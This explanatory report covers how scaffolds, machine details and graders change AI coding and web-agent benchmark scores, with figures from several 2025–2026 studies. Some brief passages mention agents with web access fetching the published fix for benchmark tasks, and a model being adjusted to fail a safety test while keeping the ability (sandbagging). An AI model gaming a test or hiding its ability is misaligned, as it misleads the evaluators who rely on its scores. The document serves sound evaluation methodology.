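The evaluator's own machine can also become overloaded. Zheng and colleagues calculate that 128 GB of memory is enough for only 32 to 64 containers if each reserves its peak of 2 to 4 GB. An evaluator might run more containers because the peaks are so short, but if several containers peak at once, the machine can run out of memory and kill one that is within its own limit. Containers also compete for processors, disks and the network, which slows the agents down and leads to more timeouts.

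*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) measures the agents' work on a dedicated machine, with fixed limits and nothing else running. Few evaluators can afford a separate machine for each episode of a large benchmark. The others can run the same number of episodes in parallel for every model, and repeat a sample of tasks one at a time to check whether the scores change.

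### What the agent can read about its machine

An agent can see some details of its machine, and these may influence its decisions. Scaffolds often include the operating system and the current folder in the model's instructions, and error messages include full file paths. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes how such details affected the company's own evaluations of coding agents.

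One evaluation measured which cloud provider agents choose when the user does not name one. It ran under a user account called "azureuser", so the name of Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure. Microsoft could not tell whether this was the agent's normal preference or a response to the path.

Folder names can have a similar effect. When a path contained a word such as "test", "demo" or "poc" (for proof of concept), agents sometimes treated the work as disposable, leaving out the login system or handling errors less carefully. An evaluator might conclude that the agent neglects security, although it might have included a login system in a folder with a neutral name. Microsoft reports that detailed instructions usually override such hints. The hints matter more when the request is vague, such as "build a REST API" (an interface through which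 programs exchange data).

The operating system affects the commands an agent uses and the software it builds. Agents usually run commands in PowerShell on Windows, and in bash or a similar shell on Linux and macOS. Models' training data contains far more bash than PowerShell, and models recover from bash errors more reliably. When Microsoft gave four models the same requests on Windows and Linux, several built the program with .NET, the company's development platform, on Windows and with Python or Node.js on Linux.

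The available coding tools can also differ. A language server is a program that checks code as it is written and flags errors, such as a number where the program expects text. On a developer's computer, an agent may receive these warnings and correct the error at once. A bare test container may have no language server, so the agent discovers the error only when the build fails, or spends several more steps writing code that depends on it.

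Microsoft gives no effect sizes for these examples. It does not report how often agents chose Azure under a neutral user name, or how many points a folder name takes off a score. In its experience, the operating system and the scaffold matter most, but it gives no figures for this either. The examples are good reasons to check these details, but they don't provide enough information to correct an existing score.

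### A neutral machine or the users' machine

An evaluator can either remove as many incidental details as possible or copy the machines on which people will use the agent. A neutral setup has a plain path such as /workspace/project, an ordinary user name and fixed versions of every tool. Other evaluators can easily rebuild it, and nothing in it suggests a particular answer. But the operating system cannot be neutral. A test on Linux favours models that use bash well, and its ranking may not hold for a company whose developers use Windows.

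Copying the users' machines solves that problem, but developers' computers differ from each other, and their editors and extensions update themselves, so a score may change within days even if the model doesn't. Outside evaluators will also struggle to reproduce a setup with one company's tools and settings.

Microsoft advises matching the users first and then controlling the smaller details. This seems right for a company choosing an agent for its own staff. It can use the staff's operating system, shell and language server, switch off automatic updates during the comparison, and still give the folders neutral names. Neutral names make the test only slightly less realistic, because a developer whose username is "azureuser" has probably already chosen a cloud provider. If half the staff use Windows and half use macOS, the company should test both and report the results separately, since an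 average could hide the fact that an agent works well on only one of them.

For a public comparison of models, a neutral Linux container is more practical, as long as the published claim is about Linux. If an evaluator suspects that a detail matters, a small experiment can settle it. For example, the evaluator can run the same tasks under two user names with every model in the comparison, changing nothing else. If the name changes one model's score but not another's, it also affects the ranking.

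## How much the scaffold changes the score

Even on a neutral machine with generous limits, the same model can score differently with two scaffolds. Epoch AI puts the difference on SWE-bench Verified at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In other comparisons, the difference is sometimes almost 50 points and sometimes no more than the gap between two runs of an unchanged agent. The size of the difference depends on the scaffolds, the tasks and the model.

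### The parts of a scaffold

In the phone-case task, each part of the scaffold could turn a failure into a success or the reverse:

| Part | How it can save an episode | How it can spoil one |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Remind the agent to check the order before finishing | Contradict the task's own instructions |
| Tools | Let the agent search the page for "blue" | Include a tool that the model keeps using wrongly |
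| Display of observations | Add the page's text to a screenshot with small print | Cut off the part of the page with the delivery address |
| Shortening of old context | Make room for more steps | Delete the office address that the agent read earlier |
| Retries | Repeat a model call after a lost connection | Place the same order twice |
| Step budget | Leave time to correct a mistake | End the episode one click before the order |
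| Stopping rule | Require a check of the result | Accept a wrong result, or keep the agent working until time runs out |

AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web questions, tells agents to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested it with a scaffold that told agents to answer anyway and mark the answer as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the benchmark graded the explanation as an attempt. The team also found that a scaffold in τ-bench's official repository included test tasks among the examples in its prompt. They had already spent about $1,000 on episodes with it, and discarded the results.

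Strong models can often work around a missing tool. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its shell in another. Claude Opus 5 usually solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard coding tasks, and its score stayed within one task of that in both tests.

Details of how the scaffold calls the model can matter more. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one. Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a reply that reaches the length limit. When Liu and Han tested Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 52 Claude Code episodes, and Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, doesn't do this. A cut-off reply ended 34 of its episodes, and 33 of those failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected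 tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 episodes, although a change of this size could be due to chance.

Step budgets and stopping rules lead to different kinds of failure. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran three open-source scaffolds, OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks with two models. By their classification, only OpenHands-SDK ever accepted a plausible but wrong solution, which it did in 14 of its 100 episodes. It also used up its 40-step budget in 17 episodes. OpenCode had no step budget, and 12% of its recorded episodes with one model and 29% with the other lasted 40 steps or more. Vats and Golev describe Goose as stopping when it is stuck and OpenCode as running out of time, but this contrast is weaker because the most common type of failure was the same for both.

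### General and specialised scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public ranking run by a team led from Princeton University. Kapoor and colleagues' paper about it covers 21,730 episodes with nine models on nine benchmarks. They write that, in earlier work, only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold.

On three benchmarks, the team tested each model with two scaffolds. For Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, these were SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, which controls the browser through automation software. The other two benchmarks were CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 SWE-bench tasks. On these, the team compared a scaffold built for that kind of task with a general one that uses the same tools and prompts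 everywhere.

The differences below are in percentage points. Some models appear at two levels of reasoning effort, and the averages give each version equal weight.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Average difference | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | SeeAct minus Browser-Use | +1.4 | −10 to +14 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Specialised minus general | +4.0 | −14 to +16 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Specialised minus general | +26.8 | −6 to +48 |

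On Online Mind2Web, the average hides large differences between scaffolds for individual models. OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort scored 14 points higher with SeeAct, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher with Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 30% with SeeAct and 36% with Browser-Use, so knowing a model's developer isn't enough to pick the better scaffold.

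The largest gaps are on SWE-bench Verified Mini. OpenAI's o3 solved 23 of the 50 tasks with SWE-Agent, the specialised scaffold, and none with the general one. The model clearly has some coding ability, so it probably scored zero because it had trouble operating the general scaffold. Such trouble can be purely technical. For example, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and those scaffolds stopped working until their developers updated them.

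Most of these scores come from single runs, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, each task is worth two points, so small differences mean little. A 46-point difference, or 23 tasks, is far too large to be noise.

### Established coding scaffolds

The gaps between scaffolds are much smaller when all of them are mature products for the same kind of work. In Vats and Golev's tests, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks with Goose and 50% with each of the other two scaffolds. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% with Goose and 46% with each of the others. The 95% interval for this eight-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, and the other gaps could easily be noise. Four of the six pass rates are also one or two tasks higher than the paper's breakdown of failures implies, and some of the differences between scaffolds are no larger than that.

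A scaffold comparison with only one episode per task can't separate the effect of a new scaffold from the effect of running the agent again. Liu and Han therefore repeated many of their runs unchanged. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The agents worked offline because, in early runs with web access, they had fetched the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen episodes.

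Four of the models also worked on a larger set of 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These are their pass rates, averaged where there were two runs:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

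Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by only 0.2 points on average across the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The clear exception in the table is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, the combination in which the cut-off replies occurred.

On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No scaffold seemed to win particular tasks reliably. When two scaffolds had different outcomes on a task in both of two runs, the same scaffold won both times in 5 of 12 cases. The equivalent figure for two models was 10 of 15.

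The only other large effect was for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its runs with OpenCode, about 14 points more than with mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than two points apart, so even for a single model, the gap on hard tasks may not carry over to easier ones.

### Planning first or acting at once

Scaffolds can also organise the work in fundamentally different ways. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three designs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that often require web searches or reading files:

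- *ReAct:* the model alternates between reasoning and acting until it has an answer.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater:* the same model plays three roles. One plans, one acts, and one checks the answer and can send it back.
- *Planner-then-executor:* the model first writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

Starace registered the predictions in advance and planned three episodes for each of 139 questions, five models and three scaffolds, or 6,255 in total. These are the results on the 86 harder questions, called Level 2, with episodes that ended in an error counted as failures:

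| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The study's main figure for Opus is a gap of 28 points, twice the 14 in this table. The larger figure leaves out episodes affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, which returned an error code that the company's software library could not read. The fault occurred only with the two planning scaffolds. It tended to occur after the scaffold had deleted old web addresses to save space, so the affected episodes were probably long ones on difficult questions. Counting them all as failures understates the gap, and leaving them out probably overstates it.

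ReAct also had different tools, with a full web browser in place of the search tool and no text editor, so its score gaps reflect both the tools and the design. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, which makes the comparison between them more informative. Haiku scored 20 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater (95% interval 12 to 29), while Gemini scored 11 points lower (4 to 19).

### Long tasks and limited context

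A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can read at once. As an episode goes on, commands, files and error messages fill it up. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of one coding scaffold. The first kept the whole history and stopped when the window was full. Once the window was half full, the second began cutting all but the four newest tool results down to their beginning and end.

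Both versions attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a time limit of 480 seconds:

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (+10.7 to +23.7) |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (+0.6 to +13.0) |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to +4.7) |

With the smallest window, the second version almost doubled the number of steps, from 3,280 to 6,517. Shortening helps largely by letting the agent continue where the first version had to stop. The tokens read per solved task also rose, from about 0.9 million to 1.1 million, so the agent did not become more efficient. The second version also reminded the model to change course when it repeated a failing command and guarded against a few common command errors. The experiment tested all these changes together,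 with one episode per task, so it doesn't show how much shortening alone contributed.

In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens its history, filled the context window in 11 of 45 episodes with Qwen3.8-27B. The two scaffolds that do shorten their history lost at most one episode this way. But they also failed most of those 11 tasks, so shortening the history would have helped mini-SWE-agent little.

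### Tokens and cost

Two scaffolds with similar scores can have very different costs. When Kapoor and colleagues ran Online Mind2Web with Claude Sonnet 4, SeeAct scored 37% and cost $246, while Browser-Use scored 40% and cost $1,577.

Vats and Golev report an even larger contrast. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose's 28,000. The Goose figure looks too low. At a 48% success rate and 18 steps per episode, it works out at about 750 tokens per step. Scaffolds normally resend their instructions and the history at every step, and mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool descriptions alone take up about 800 tokens. Goose reports its usage only as a single total, which may leave out most of the resent text.

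Liu and Han calculated costs from separate counts of new, repeated and generated text, using one price list per model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, about 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent's. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens in total with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps with it, compared with 104 with Claude Code, and each step resent the history of the earlier ones.

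### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the range of scaffolds they compare. A study that includes a scaffold the model can barely operate will find a large effect, while one that compares three popular products will usually find a small one. The adapter that connects a scaffold to the benchmark also affects the score. In *Claw-SWE-bench*, which Liu and Han review, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. If it had been tested only with the minimal adapter, most of the gap between it and the other scaffolds would have been due to the adapter.

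Limits on context, steps or reply length widen the gaps between scaffolds because scaffolds differ most in what they do when they reach a limit. In Lewis's study, the 17-point gap disappeared when the context window was large enough. The type of task may matter too. Vats and Golev found that OpenHands-SDK succeeded on 69% of attempts at writing new programs, compared with 38% for each of the other scaffolds, but this is based on eight tasks with two models. No scaffold was consistently ahead on the other types of task.

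When a study tests few tasks, chance alone can produce a gap between scaffolds, especially if the study reports the distance between its best and worst. Suppose a rerun changes 13% of the outcomes on 45 tasks, equally often in each direction. Each run's score then has a standard deviation of almost 4 points from chance alone. The average gap between the best and worst of three identical scaffolds would be about 6 points, and with five it would be about 9. On 445 tasks with 7% of the outcomes changing, the average gap for three identical scaffolds would be only 1.5 points.

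It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Epoch AI says the scaffold's effect is largest for weaker models, and Starace had predicted the same. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. (These figures leave out the episodes hit by the interface fault.) One possible reason for the difference is that Opus was already close to its ceiling on the easier questions, so a better scaffold could add little. Evaluators therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

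### When the ranking depends on the scaffold

Suppose two models attempt a set of shop tasks with two scaffolds, X and Y, and the scores are free of noise:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 52 | 58 |
| Model B | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| Average | 61 | 56 | 58.5 |

Model A leads by 6 points with scaffold X, and model B leads by 8 with scaffold Y. Three numbers summarise the table:

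- The average model effect, A minus B, is 58 − 59 = −1.
- The average scaffold effect, X minus Y, is 61 − 56 = 5.
- The interaction is the difference between A's two leads over B, 6 − (−8) = 14.

Here scaffold X adds 12 points to A's score and takes 2 off B's. If X helped both models equally, the interaction would be zero and A's lead would be the same with either scaffold.

In general, the score of model *m* with scaffold *s* is

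*Y*ₘₛ = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₛ + *γ*ₘₛ

where *μ* is the overall average, *α* the model's average effect, *β* the scaffold's average effect, and *γ* what is particular to this combination. When both models use the same scaffold, the difference between them is

*Y*(A, *s*) − *Y*(B, *s*) = (*α*(A) − *α*(B)) + (*γ*(A, *s*) − *γ*(B, *s*))

Using a common scaffold removes its average effect *β* from the comparison, but the *γ* terms remain. In the example they come to +7 with scaffold X and −7 with scaffold Y, so the comparison gives −1 + 7 = 6 with X and −1 − 7 = −8 with Y. A common scaffold therefore favours the model that suits it. With two scaffolds, the ranking reverses whenever half the interaction is larger than the average gap between the models.

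The same calculation for four pairs of real models gives these results in percentage points:

| Models and benchmark | Gap with one scaffold | Gap with the other | Average gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 minus Claude Sonnet 4, Online Mind2Web | +5 (SeeAct) | −8 (Browser-Use) | −1.5 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 minus Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA Level 2 | +2.7 (Planner-Actor-Rater) | −3.9 (Planner-then-executor) | −0.6 | 6.6 |
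| Claude Opus 4.1 minus o4-mini (low), SWE-bench Verified Mini | +36 (general) | 0 (SWE-Agent) | +18 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash minus Qwen3.8-27B, SWE-bench Verified | +13.5 (OpenCode) | +2.5 (mini-SWE-agent) | +8.0 | 11 |

The ranking reverses in the first two cases. In the third, a large lead becomes a tie, and in the fourth the same model stays ahead by a very different margin. These pairs stand out in their studies, so a typical interaction is smaller. An interaction is also noisier than a single score because it combines four scores. If their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is twice that of one score. Some of the 13 points in the first row may be chance. On GAIA as a whole, Starace's test for an interaction across all five models was significant (p < 0.0001).

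Training is one likely cause of these interactions. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on trajectories from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run with another. A common scaffold could therefore favour the developer whose models were trained with the most similar one. But the advantage need not be large. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about two points higher with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the other two scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 19 and 23 with the others.

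A common scaffold works well when the interaction between model and scaffold is small. On the 445 tasks, the score difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent ranged from −1.8 to +2.0 points across the four models, so switching scaffolds changed the gap between any two models by at most 3.8 points. A model that leads another by more than two points on average over these two scaffolds would therefore lead with either of them.

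## Choosing a scaffold to hold fixed

Evaluators usually have to choose a scaffold before they know how strongly the models will interact with it. The best guide is the question they want to answer. There are four main choices:

| Scaffold | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal scaffold for all models | Which model does best with the same simple tools? | It may suit some models better than others |
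| Each model's own product scaffold | Which complete agent works best for its users? | The score doesn't separate the model from the product |
| The best scaffold found for each model with equal effort | How much can each model do if somebody works to bring it out? | Effort is hard to equalise |
| Several scaffolds, with every model in each | Does the ranking hold when the scaffold changes? | The cost grows with every combination |

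### The case for each choice

A single minimal scaffold gives every model the same instructions, tools and limits. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wing shapes at the same air density, temperature and speed. The tunnel shows how much the shape contributes, though it doesn't imitate a real flight. A simple scaffold also has few parts that could favour one developer's models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI recommends comparing models with mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line.

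A company choosing a coding agent for its staff will probably use Claude with Claude Code or GPT with Codex, so it should test those combinations. But Zhu and colleagues reject product scaffolds for comparing models, because developers tune them for their own models. If a competitor's model were tested in Claude Code, its score would partly depend on how well it works with software that Anthropic designed for Claude.

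Testing each model with each scaffold shows how much the choice of scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues consider two models and two scaffolds the minimum for this comparison, with everything else held constant. They tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one added retries and shortened the context, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

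| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model came first with each scaffold. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, which the team presents as support for its view that the scaffold often matters more than the model. But the team had picked three models that were close together on a public leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, and both choices raise the ratio. Some of the reversals are also fragile. With the improved scaffold, Kimi led GPT-5.4 by one episode out of 200.

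### Do product scaffolds get more out of a model?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of reasoning and acting. Before every action, Triframe gets a strategy from an adviser, generates several possible actions, uses raters to compare them and carries out the best.

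Some readers suspected that these scaffolds made models look weaker than they are, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested this on two models from 2025, comparing Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

To allow for chance, METR used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, very close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it looked somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

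METR also considered whether the product scaffolds had run short of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and its score with Claude Code was still rising near the end of that budget. Raising the budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon. METR then read episodes in which a product scaffold had done much worse than the scaffold it was compared with. It found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them.

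One likely reason for the result is that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more, as if a user were reading. Opus sometimes completed its to-do list, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

Product scaffolds may still help in some cases. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may be better at using Codex, and it describes its adapters as rough. Its standard scaffolds were also a demanding comparison. Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR probably compared each product with the better of its two scaffolds for that model.

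On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite Opus 4.5 scores of 45.9% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. An evaluator who uses a general scaffold should therefore check it against a product scaffold on the tasks they are using.

### When a weak scaffold hides an ability

This check matters most in safety evaluations. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model cannot break into a company network, but the model failed only because the scaffold cut off its error messages. Anyone with a better scaffold could then use the model to break in. METR's 2024 guidelines add that someone might steal a model and train it further, and that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the test while keeping most of the ability being tested.

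METR therefore recommends the best available scaffold, which should at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and manage long tasks within its context window. An evaluator with several versions should use the one that performs best. The evaluator improves the scaffold on a set of development tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks. How to treat a failure depends on its cause:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit its answer unchecked with most of its tokens unused. The evaluator fixes these even during the final test, or counts the episode as a success.
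- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development tasks but leaves them in the final score.
- *Trade-offs* have a fix that helps with some tasks and may harm others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for instance, but one that checks less may miss errors. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or work on them during development and accept what remains.

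METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. Distinguishing spurious failures from real ones is also partly a matter of judgement, so METR suggests that a third party review those decisions.

These rules aim at a high estimate of what one model can do. To rank several models, the evaluator also has to give each the same development tasks, working time and number of trial runs, and apply the same rules about repairs. Otherwise the model that receives the most attention gains an advantage, partly through luck. If *k* scaffolds are equally good and each score varies by chance with standard deviation *σ*, the expected best score is

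*μ* + *c*ₖ*σ*

where *μ* is the true score and, for normally distributed errors, *c*ₖ is 0.56 for two scaffolds and 1.54 for ten. With *σ* at 4 points, the best of two scores would be 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of ten 6.2 points. An evaluator who tries ten scaffolds for model A and two for model B therefore gives A almost 4 points for nothing. Choosing the scaffold on the development tasks and reporting only the score on new ones removes this bonus.

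Equal working time still doesn't guarantee equal results, because engineers may know one family of models better than another.

### Scaffolds for models that build websites

In some benchmarks, the agent builds something that the evaluator must then test. WebGen-Bench (2025) has 101 instructions for building websites and 647 test cases for checking the finished sites. An instruction might ask for a phone-case shop with a working basket. According to *Asuka-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o wrote the test cases, and a browsing agent called WebVoyager runs them on each site.

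The software that turns the instruction into a website is a *generation scaffold*. To compare models, the evaluator has to fix at least six parts of it:

| Part | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Prompt | One model knows that no user is present, while another stops to ask a question |
| Tools | One model can open and test its site before submitting it, while another cannot |
| Starter files | One model begins with a working template, another with an empty folder |
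| Output format | The evaluation harness expects a project with several files, but the model returns a single page |
| Retries | Only some models get a second attempt after an empty reply |
| Budget | One model has more steps or tokens for correcting mistakes |

In *VISTA* (2026), the prompt tells agents that they are working unattended and that ending with a question counts as failure. One version of the prompt gives no command for creating the starter files, so the agent's choice of framework becomes part of the test.

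An unfamiliar scaffold can greatly lower a model's score. *WebGen-R1* (2026) left WebGen-LM out of its comparison because that model's developers had trained it on recordings from another scaffold, Bolt.diy. In the study's own set-up, almost none of WebGen-LM's websites worked. A score near zero would have been poor evidence of how well it could build websites with Bolt.diy.

Retries can change the task as well as the number of attempts. *HTMLCure* (2026) uses a minimal prompt that asks for one self-contained HTML file, and its software rejects empty or incomplete replies. If a model's provider requires it, the software can retry sensitive tasks with an added request to demonstrate only the interface. Models that receive this request have a different and perhaps easier task, so the evaluator should record which ones did.

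Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, measured how much the generation scaffold matters. They gave 13 models the same 1,000 requests in two settings. In one, the model worked in a scaffold with starter files for React, a common framework for websites, and could edit files, install packages, build the project and search the web. In the other, it received only the request and wrote a single HTML file. The scores run from 0 to 100:

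| Model | React scaffold | Single HTML file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 78.6 | +0.8 |
| Mimo-V2-Pro | 76.3 | 73.9 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9 | 72.6 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 73.5 | +8.6 |

Nine of the 13 models scored higher without the scaffold, although it gave them far more tools. Mimo led Gemini by 11.4 points in one setting and by 0.4 in the other. The settings differed in tools, starter files and output format, so the results don't show which of these hurt Gemini's performance. A model graded the output, and its overall preferences between websites matched people's in 61.6% of comparisons, so differences of a point or two mean little.

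Some failures that look like bad code may come from the testing software. In the React setting, the testing software caused 79% of installation failures, for example when two sites tried to use the same network port. The other 21% were errors in the code.

The agent that tests the website also has a scaffold, which the evaluator has to hold fixed separately. *WebViSE* (2026) used ByteDance's Seed2.0 Lite to operate the browser for both WebGen-Bench and *Cookie-Bench*, with GPT-5.4 scoring WebGen-Bench and GPT-5 scoring *Cookie-Bench*. A team using a stronger browsing agent might find more working buttons on the same websites. *WebCraftBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks because they make it hard to tell whether a website is broken or the testing agent made a mistake.

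Evaluators of finished products cannot fix most parts of the scaffold, but they can fix how they use the product. *From Prompt to Product* (2025) submitted the same prompts word for word to every product, kept the default settings, allowed one attempt and collected each product's results within a short period. When Bolt and Replit asked a question before building, the evaluators picked one of the offered answers at random. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) compared its own method with Codex 0.46.0, Claude Code 2.0.0 and Bolt.diy 0.0.7, giving them all the same description and homepage design. The version numbers matter because these products change often.

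*Asuka-Bench* objects that such tests give the agent one complete description and one attempt, while real clients start with vague wishes and refine them. This limits what the scores show about everyday work. Evaluators need not let the scaffold vary to address this, because they can standardise the follow-up requests too.

### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can help so much that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes this problem in its authors' own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to collect trade records from a simulated data service that returns them page by page. It should retry failed requests, remove duplicate records and rows that are totals, and submit the cleaned records with a log of its work.

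In the original version, the scaffold repeated the requests, fetched every page, cleaned the records and submitted them. The model only filled in a few fields.

A separate fault was that the grader never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked whether the submission had the right form and matched its own description. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

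As a result, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script that used no language model scored 96.8. Two much weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, got identical scores in every episode of one task.

The authors then defined three levels of scaffolding:

- *L0:* the scaffold makes all the important decisions.
- *L1:* the scaffold fetches the pages and writes the final file, but the model decides whether to retry or skip a failed request.
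- *L2:* the model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

To separate the two faults, they ran seven models at L0 and L2 on one task with duplicate records, and graded every episode with both the old grader and a new one. The new grader used the F1 score, which is 1 only if the submission contains all the correct records and nothing else. These are the results for five of the models:

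| Model | L0, old grader | L0, new grader | L2, old grader | L2, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The scores showed which models had done the work only when both the grader and the scaffold were replaced. With only the grader replaced, all seven models still tied, because the old scaffold had submitted the same records for each. With only the scaffold replaced, the models' scores differed but were inaccurate. The old grader gave 0.768 to GPT-5's perfect records and 0.523 to Llama's entirely wrong ones.

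With both repairs in place, eight models attempted five tasks ten times each. Average scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The scaffold therefore has to let the model make the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure. An evaluator can list these decisions, such as when to retry, and check in the scaffold's code whether the model or the scaffold makes each one. If the scaffold makes any of them, the evaluator can hand those decisions to the model or report the score as a result for the whole agent.

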